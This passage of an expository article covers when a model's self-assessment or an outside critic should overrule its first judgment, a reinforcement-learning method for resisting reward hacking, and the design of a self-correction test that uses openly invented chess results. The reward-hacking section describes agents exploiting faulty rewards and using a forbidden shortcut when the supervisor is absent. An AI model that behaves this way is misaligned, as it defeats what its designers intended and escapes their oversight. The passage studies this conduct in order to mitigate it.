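In 181 cases the vote was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. The second model picked the correct plan in 90 of them, compared with an expected 66 for random choice. But it also overturned 175 of the vote's 1,141 correct choices. Using the second model only after close votes removed much of the harm, but the best such rule gained just four cases, which is well within chance.

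### A reliable critic that is wrong where it intervenes

The philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) explains in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* why a good average record doesn't settle which judgment should prevail. Agolli imagines an agent that finds a security flaw in a software library by sound reasoning. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but can't identify a mistake. When the agent assesses itself, it accepts the warning and judges its conclusion unjustified, but it continues to believe the conclusion.

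Agolli then considers 1,000 conclusions that have received such a warning, 100 based on sound reasoning and 900 on defective reasoning. An internal signal, such as the agent's confidence, is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the defective ones. The agent keeps a conclusion when the signal is present. The self-assessment has no access to this signal but uses a different clue, such as the result of an imperfect check.

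| | Self-assessment approves | Self-assessment rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Signal present, so the agent keeps the conclusion | 38 sound, 1 defective | 57 sound, 44 defective |
| Signal absent, so the agent gives it up | 2 sound, 19 defective | 3 sound, 836 defective |

The self-assessment is right 920 times, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. But it can overrule the agent only in the 101 cases at the top right, where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and it is wrong in 57 of those.

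The self-assessment's rejections are much less reliable when they conflict with the agent's first judgment. Only 6 percent of all 940 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects are sound. But the agent keeps only the ones with the signal, which is far more common when the reasoning was sound, and 56 percent of those are sound. Most of the self-assessment's correct rejections are of conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway.

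The drawback of overruling is visible when each policy gains one point for every sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for every defective conclusion.

| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion after a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those the self-assessment approves | 40 | 20 | +20 |
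| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep those with the signal, unless the self-assessment rejects them | 38 | 1 | +37 |

Letting the self-assessment overrule the agent lowers the score from 50 to 37. Agolli calls this rule the veto, but it is much stricter than the veto in Nous because any rejection removes a conclusion.

A self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times, so being right 920 times is only a small improvement. The agent's signal is right 950 times, so in this example the more accurate one overall is also the better one to follow. That isn't always true, because a self-assessment could be more accurate than the agent overall by accepting many sound conclusions that the agent wrongly gives up, and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would remove a conclusion.

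The result also depends on how the harm of keeping a defective conclusion compares with the benefit of keeping a sound one. If the harm were more than about 1.3 times the benefit, the 44 defective conclusions would outweigh the 57 sound ones, and the self-assessment should prevail. An agent that reports harmless software bugs and one that approves medical treatment could therefore need different rules even if they had the same error rate.

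The critic can also be right when the two disagree. In *COMED* (2026), when a verifying model strongly disagreed with an answer, the answer was confidently wrong about 66 percent of the time. In some settings, however, confidently wrong answers made up 60 to 65 percent of all cases, so the disagreement added little information there.

### Three philosophical views of a credible warning

Philosophers call a warning about the quality of someone's reasoning *higher-order evidence*. They use the term *epistemic akrasia* for holding a belief while judging it unjustified. Agolli describes three views of what the agent in the software example should do.

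Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz have defended the **defeat view**, on which the credible warning removes the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up its belief. If it kept the belief, it could reason that the flaw is real, that its evidence doesn't support this, and that the evidence must therefore be misleading. This reasoning would let it dismiss any warning by relying on the conclusion in question, which is a form of bootstrapping.

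Michael Titelbaum defends the **right-reason view**. He also holds that it is irrational to keep a belief while judging it unjustified, but argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If the agent's reasoning was sound, its judgment that the belief is unjustified is the mistake, and it should give up that judgment. But an agent that can't tell whether a warning about its reasoning is misleading doesn't know when this advice applies.

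Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and others hold **level-splitting views**, on which both attitudes can be justified at once. The code supports the belief that there is a flaw, and the warning supports the judgment that the reasoning was probably bad. These views fit the fact that the two kinds of evidence concern different questions, but their defenders have to explain why the views don't allow the agent to ignore every warning.

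Lasonen-Aarnio answers that someone who keeps beliefs regardless of credible warnings has a bad habit, even if a particular belief remains justified, because such warnings are usually right. A habit of yielding only to accurate warnings would be better, but people normally can't have it, because they would need to detect errors they had failed to notice. This reasoning is also the best argument for building a machine that always yields to its self-assessment, and it doesn't require settling which of the three views is correct.

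Agolli replies that whether a machine can tell accurate warnings from misleading ones is an empirical question. Part of a model may respond to information about its errors that the model can't use when assessing itself. In a study by Orgad and colleagues that Agolli cites, a classifier reading a language model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model itself gave 0.74. Another study found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice.

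These findings make Agolli's example plausible but don't show that any existing system works this way. They concern whether answers are right, and an answer can be right even if the reasoning was bad. No study has yet shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a credible warning even though the model can't use that signal when it assesses itself.

### Why agreement can't be the goal

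Rewarding the system whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't free a developer from deciding which should prevail. Agolli shows that this reward can't distinguish changes that correct errors from changes that introduce them.

Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate. Each keeps 140 conclusions, and each has a self-assessment that rejects everything. The first system's kept conclusions include 95 sound ones, and the second's include only 45. The two systems need opposite repairs, even though their records of warnings, conclusions and self-assessments look identical.

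| Change that produces agreement | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion that the self-assessment rejects | Score falls from +50 to 0 | Score rises from −50 to 0 |
| Have the self-assessment approve whatever the system keeps | Correct assessments rise from 900 to 950 | Correct assessments fall from 900 to 850 |

Both changes remove all disagreement, so a reward for agreement favors neither. Only independent evidence about which conclusions are sound can show which change helps. Disagreement can even increase when a system improves, for example if its self-assessment starts to detect an error that remains in its first judgment.

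Agolli proposes a principle called *Comparative Authority*, under which a system should examine a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, but not automatically withdraw it. The system should let the self-assessment withdraw conclusions only if there is evidence that it helps separate sound from defective reasoning behind the conclusions the system would otherwise keep. The self-assessment should have access to the information that guides the first judgment, but it must also make its own checks, since repeating the first judgment adds nothing.

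In Agolli's example, the agent should use rejections to decide which conclusions to check, not which to withdraw. Of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent must report its conclusions under the same scoring as before, but can first check any of them. Each check deducts 0.2 points and always catches a defect. Reporting all 140 without checks scores 50, and checking all of them scores 67. Checking only the 101 rejected ones scores 73.8, while withdrawing them scores 37.

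A system's check on itself should overrule its first judgment only if the check adds something that judgment lacked. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds of check on 150 competition mathematics questions. Three language models each answered every question 16 times, and the majority answer stood unless enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one.

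When the same model made eight further attempts by reasoning, at least five agreed on a different answer in only 1 percent of cases. When the majority answer was wrong, the new attempts usually disagreed with each other, and in 31 percent of those cases most of them repeated the mistake. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled no right ones. Requiring all eight to agree reduced the corrections to 1.7 per 100.

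A different model can also supply the check, but then the first judgment may be unnecessary. Letting the stronger Qwen3-30B overrule a weaker model raised the weaker model's accuracy by 14 points, but a simple vote among the same eight Qwen answers did at least as well without the weaker model. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that check answers to questions about videos. A checker may beat the majority vote because it solves the questions better, not because it chooses well among the answers it is given.

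### Refusing to learn from suspicious rewards

A system's current value estimates can also overrule new experience. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method in which an agent uses its current estimates to decide what it will learn from. The method is designed to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high rewards without doing what the designer intended.

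The agent first learns from experience that contains no hacking. From this it builds a model of which actions bring rewards, along with its usual value estimates. When it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the predicted one, it goes through these steps:

1. It copies itself twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
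2. It simulates how each copy would behave.
3. It scores both with its present reward model and value estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It accepts the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

In one test, the agent had to push a box upward, but a faulty cell gave it a 5-point bonus whenever it stepped there. Collecting the bonus repeatedly pushed the box down. A copy of the agent that had learned from the bonus therefore scored worse by the old estimates, and the agent rejected the experience. When the researchers moved the bonus where it didn't interfere with pushing the box up, the agent accepted the experience.

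Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Agents using the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In one grid world, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked there only when the simulation tracked the real state of the plants, so the agent needed accurate information from outside its own senses to correct its estimates.

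Opryshko and colleagues prove how far the rule can go wrong. If the agent's scores for both copies are within ε of their true performance, then

- accepting an experience lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it, and
- the agent never rejects an experience that would raise true performance by more than 2ε.

With exact simulations of *n* steps, the error of the scores is limited by

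ε ≤ (1 − γ^*n*) / (1 − γ) × (largest error of the reward model) + γ^*n* × (largest error of the value estimates)

Most of the grid worlds used 30 steps and a discount factor γ of 0.95. If the reward model were never off by more than 0.05 and the value estimates never by more than 1, ε would be about 1, and the rule could go wrong by at most 2 points. But these limits must hold in every situation, including those the agent has never seen, so the largest errors could be far greater in practice. If ε is large, the guarantee allows both serious harm and the loss of valuable lessons.

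The rule protects a good estimate when the early experience taught the agent what the designer wanted and the new reward is wrong, but it entrenches a bad estimate when the early experience was misleading and the new reward is right. The agent can't tell these cases apart from its own scores. In one of the grid worlds, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. The agent first trains with a supervisor who is always present and penalizes it for using the cell. Later the supervisor is sometimes absent and the penalty disappears, but the agent rejects the experience that would teach it that the shortcut now earns more reward. This is correct because the designer wants the agent to avoid the cell at all times. If the designer had meant the penalty to apply only under supervision, the agent would receive the same rewards and wrongly reject the same experience.

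A mistaken estimate can also last longer under this rule than in ordinary learning. An agent that tries an underrated action by chance may now discard the surprisingly good result, so the estimate determines which evidence can correct it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimate can "entrench bad preferences".

The experiments confirm that the early experience matters, since the method did no better than ordinary learning without it. Rejections became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors from one to ten, a purely visual change that made the reward model's predictions much worse.

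The rejection rule wasn't always needed. Opryshko and colleagues also tested agents that accepted every experience but learned from rewards predicted by their early reward model, which stayed fixed. These agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but their performance collapsed in the task with the supervisor. Most of the protection may therefore come from good early data, with the rule helping where the reward model learned from that data has errors.

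Gao and colleagues adjust a critic's influence throughout training according to how well its judgments match real outcomes, which the critic doesn't control. For each training task, their agent plays one main episode and three branches that each try a different action at a randomly chosen step. The outcomes show how often the critic's comparisons were right when the values differed by a similar amount. The more reliable such comparisons have been, the more the policy and the critic learn from new ones. With about the same amount of real experience, the full method reached 87.5 percent success in the household game, compared with 63.5 percent for standard training.

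## What would a complete test look like?

A complete test states one claim in advance, checks it against exact values, and includes enough comparisons to rule out other explanations for a shrinking error. The example below illustrates this for chess endings, and all its results are invented.

### The claim and what would count against it

The system is a language model trained only on chess games. It writes out lines of play from a position, then estimates the position's value for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its analysis varies between attempts, so its estimates do too. The claim is that *the system reduces its value error on new endgame types when it revises its estimates without seeing oracle values*.

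An endgame type is a combination of pieces, such as rook against pawn. The experimenter picks 60 types with up to five pieces, for which tablebases give exact values, and uses half for training and the rest for testing. The games the system originally learned from stop before they reach any of the test types.

Sadmine and colleagues prepared their positions by generating every arrangement of the pieces, removing illegal positions and mirrored duplicates, and resetting the move count for the fifty-move rule. They left out lost positions because no move there can make the result worse. A test of value estimates must include lost positions too, so the experimenter draws 20 positions from each test type, 600 in total, with equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, which means a system that always answered "draw" would be right a third of the time.

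As before, an estimate is right if it is less than 0.5 from the tablebase value. Before running anything, the experimenter writes down three results that would count against the claim:

- Revision does not correct significantly more estimates than it spoils.
- Starting again with the same amount of computation works as well as revising.
- The mean absolute error does not fall.

The plan also needs a rule for small subgroups, where chance can produce striking results. The analysis program in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample". The chess experiment has only 20 positions per type, so the experimenter likewise reports the results for each type without testing them for significance.

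### Seven arms

Every arm starts from the same first estimates for the same 600 positions.

| Arm | What the system gets | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | Nothing, so its first estimate stands | – | – |
| Fresh re-estimate | The position again, without its earlier work | No revision | Luck and extra computation |
| Unaided revision | Its own estimate and analysis, to check for mistakes | Fresh re-estimate | The benefit of examining its own work |
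| "Wrong" signal | The same, plus a message on every wrong estimate | Unaided revision | The benefit of being told where the errors are |
| Random signal | The same number of messages, on random positions | "Wrong" signal | The benefit of the signal being accurate |
| Oracle training | Tablebase values for the 30 training types | No revision | What it can learn from correct values |
| Oracle training with planted errors | The same values, some deliberately wrong | Oracle training | How far it copies the reference's mistakes |

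The fresh re-estimate averages several new attempts so that it uses as much computation as the unaided revision. In the two signal arms, the system revises only the estimates that receive a message.

The random signal is necessary because feedback can help even if its content doesn't matter. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code after a failed task. Across 145 revisions, the repair rate was 8.3 percent for the failure the agent had been shown and 11.6 percent for its other failures, so there was no sign that the feedback directed the repair. A controlled experiment in the same paper compared feedback about the failure to be repaired with feedback about another failure of the same kind. The relevant feedback raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, but only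 by a non-significant 7 points for Phi-4-mini.

### Scoring

The experimenter records the correction and spoiling rates, the mean absolute error, and the mean signed error, which shows whether the system tends to overrate or underrate positions.

To measure detection, the experimenter has the system flag estimates as wrong before it revises any. In the unaided arm, the system then revises only the flagged estimates.

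To test whether the repairs last, the experimenter then trains one copy of the system on its revised estimates and another on its first estimates. Both copies evaluate 600 more positions from the test types, without revising. If the repairs last, the copy trained on revised estimates should evaluate them more accurately.

### McNemar's test and the number of positions

Each position has an estimate before revision and one after it, so the results come in pairs. Positions that are right both times, or wrong both times, don't show whether revision helps. *McNemar's test*, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, uses only the positions that change. If *b* estimates go from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, then

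*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If revision made no difference to accuracy overall, each change would be equally likely to raise or lower it, and *z* would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

The experimenter should choose the version of the test in advance, because different versions can give *p*-values on opposite sides of 0.05. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example with 161 patients, of whom 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.033, but an "exact" version gives 0.053. The paper recommends against the exact version because it misses too many real effects.

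The number of positions needed depends on the share *d* that change and on the difference δ between the shares that improve and get worse:

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists, at 80 percent. Suppose the experimenter expects 12 percent of all estimates to go from wrong to right and 6 percent from right to wrong. Then *d* is 0.18 and δ is 0.06:

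*n* = (1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.420)² / 0.0036 ≈ 390

A smaller test would often miss the effect. Card and colleagues add that when an underpowered test does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size. In one comparison of video question-answering methods, from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), the methods differed in correctness on 35 of 200 questions, and the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points.

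Testing a strong system requires many more positions because the system has fewer errors to correct. In most of the endings that Sadmine and colleagues tested, the networks of Stockfish and Leela chose a wrong move less than 5 percent of the time. If 1.2 percent of estimates improved and 0.6 percent got worse, the test would need about 3,900 positions.

Positions of the same type also tend to change together, so 20 rook endings provide less information than 20 unrelated positions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, corrects for this by multiplying the required number by

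1 + (items per group − 1) × correlation within groups

With 20 positions per type and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, which raises the requirement from 390 to about 540, so the planned 600 are enough. The correction can be far larger. For one pair of language models, Kotawala found that grouping the questions by subject raised the requirement from 432 to 13,621, because the models differed mainly in certain subjects.

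The claim requires two significant results, one against the first estimates and one against the fresh re-estimates. Because both tests must succeed, the experimenter doesn't need a stricter significance level, which would be necessary if one success among several tests were enough. With three such tests, dividing the 5 percent level among them would raise the basic requirement from 390 to about 520.

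### Reading the invented results

| Arm | Right afterwards | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 360 (60.0%) | – | – | +0.12 | 0.46 |
| Fresh re-estimate | 366 (61.0%) | 60 | 54 | +0.12 | 0.45 |
| Unaided revision | 396 (66.0%) | 72 | 36 | +0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Wrong" signal | 492 (82.0%) | 132 | 0 | +0.05 | 0.32 |
| Random signal | 328 (54.7%) | 53 | 85 | +0.10 | 0.49 |
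| Oracle training | 444 (74.0%) | 120 | 36 | +0.01 | 0.32 |
| Oracle training with planted errors | 420 (70.0%) | 114 | 54 | −0.04 | 0.35 |

The fresh re-estimate corrected a quarter of the 240 wrong estimates but made nearly as many right ones wrong. An experimenter who retested only the wrong estimates would have mistaken those corrections for evidence of self-correction.

Unaided revision had a correction rate of 30 percent and a spoiling rate of 10 percent. McNemar's test gives *z* = 3.5, or 2.9 after correcting for grouping (*p* = 0.003). Revision was right and the fresh re-estimate wrong on 78 positions, and the reverse was true on 48, which gives a corrected *z* of 2.3 (*p* = 0.02). The mean absolute error also fell, so the claim meets all three conditions. The 95 percent interval for the gain is wide, from about 2 to 10 points. The signed error hardly changed, so the system still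 overrates positions in general. The test covered only endings with few pieces, so the result can't be extended to middlegames.

The system had flagged 90 of its 240 wrong estimates and 60 of its 360 right ones. It repaired 72 of the 90, or 80 percent, so most of the remaining errors were ones it hadn't flagged.

The "wrong" signal raised accuracy to 82 percent, but this is weak evidence that the system can repair its errors. Guessing after the signal would correct about half of the 240 errors, and the system corrected 132, a difference that chance could explain. It again repaired 72 of the 90 errors it had flagged on its own, but only 60 of the other 150. Better detection alone might therefore not help it much with the errors it misses.

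In the random-signal arm, 96 of the 240 messages were, by chance, about wrong estimates. The system repaired 55 percent of those estimates, the same share as with the accurate signal. This is expected, because the message about a wrong estimate is identical in both arms. The other 144 messages were false, and the system followed 85 of them, abandoning a correct estimate each time. The accurate signal therefore helped by directing revision to positions where the estimate was wrong.

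Oracle training raised accuracy to 74 percent on the new types, compared with 93 percent on new positions of the training types. Some of what the system learned carried over, but it learned from correct values, so this isn't self-correction. Testing on new types matters because a network can store the answers. One of the AI agents in Garrido Merchán's study built a chess network that reads out precomputed distances to mate, which is enough for perfect play in the endings it covers.

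For the last arm, the experimenter had changed the training value to a draw in every won position with the losing king in a corner. The general scores in the table barely show the effect of this change. The experimenter therefore adds 100 won positions of this kind from the test types, all of which the system had evaluated correctly before training. The copy trained with the planted errors evaluates 71 of them as draws, compared with 9 for the copy trained on correct values. The copy trained with errors has clearly learned the false rule and applies it to new types. This doesn't cast doubt on the unaided revision, which never used those values.

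The persistence test is inconclusive about whether the repairs last. The copy trained on revised estimates was right on 372 of the further positions, and the other copy on 366. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about −3 to +5 percentage points.

Showing that two copies differ by less than 5 points requires an *equivalence test* and usually more data. If the copies disagree on 21 percent of positions, the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives about 520 positions for 80 percent power. That formula allows for a chance failure at only one of the two limits, −5 or +5. Allowing for both raises the number to about 720, and correcting for grouping raises it to about 1,000.

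### Without an exact oracle

For open-ended research or advice, nobody can look up the right value, so the experimenter has to test a narrower claim, such as that expert judges approve the revised answer more often than the original when they don't know which came first. This measures how much revision changes the system's disagreement with the judges, which may differ from how much it changes the value error.

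Errors by the judges make the test less sensitive. Suppose they misjudge a random 10 percent of answers, independently for each version. A true gain of 6 points then appears as 4.8, and the test needs about 1,000 items instead of the 390 calculated earlier. Adding items doesn't help if revision makes answers longer or more confident and the judges consistently prefer such answers. The experimenter should therefore set the same length limit for both versions and hold out a second group of judges as a reference.

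Parts of an open-ended task can still have exact answers. The experimenter can put a known calculation error into a research draft, or include forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known. Detection and repair can be measured exactly on these parts, though inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The experimenter can also still plant errors in training labels, but only on questions where the right answer is known.

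When the system gives advice, the experimenter can randomly give people the first or the revised version and compare their outcomes. This comparison measures the average benefit of revision without relying on judges. It can't measure correction and spoiling rates, because each person follows only one version and nobody learns how the other would have turned out.

In a complete test, the random-signal arm is a placebo made from real feedback. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes such a placebo for models that write software tests. The real feedback listed which known faults the earlier tests had caught. The placebo had the same format and length but assigned the faults to tests at random, and a third arm generated new tests without feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used placebo controls in small code models to separate the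 parts of the feedback, and found that the useful part was error information from running the code, not the model's own reflection.

Tests on open-ended tasks also need a control arm that withholds the evidence the answer should depend on. In *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots had to find out their own body colour from a mirror and go to the matching cube. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 90 percent of runs with the mirror and 52 percent without it, although nothing else in the room revealed the robot's colour. A similar test for a research assistant would withhold the key documents. If its revised answers improve just as much without them, the improvement didn't come from checking the evidence.
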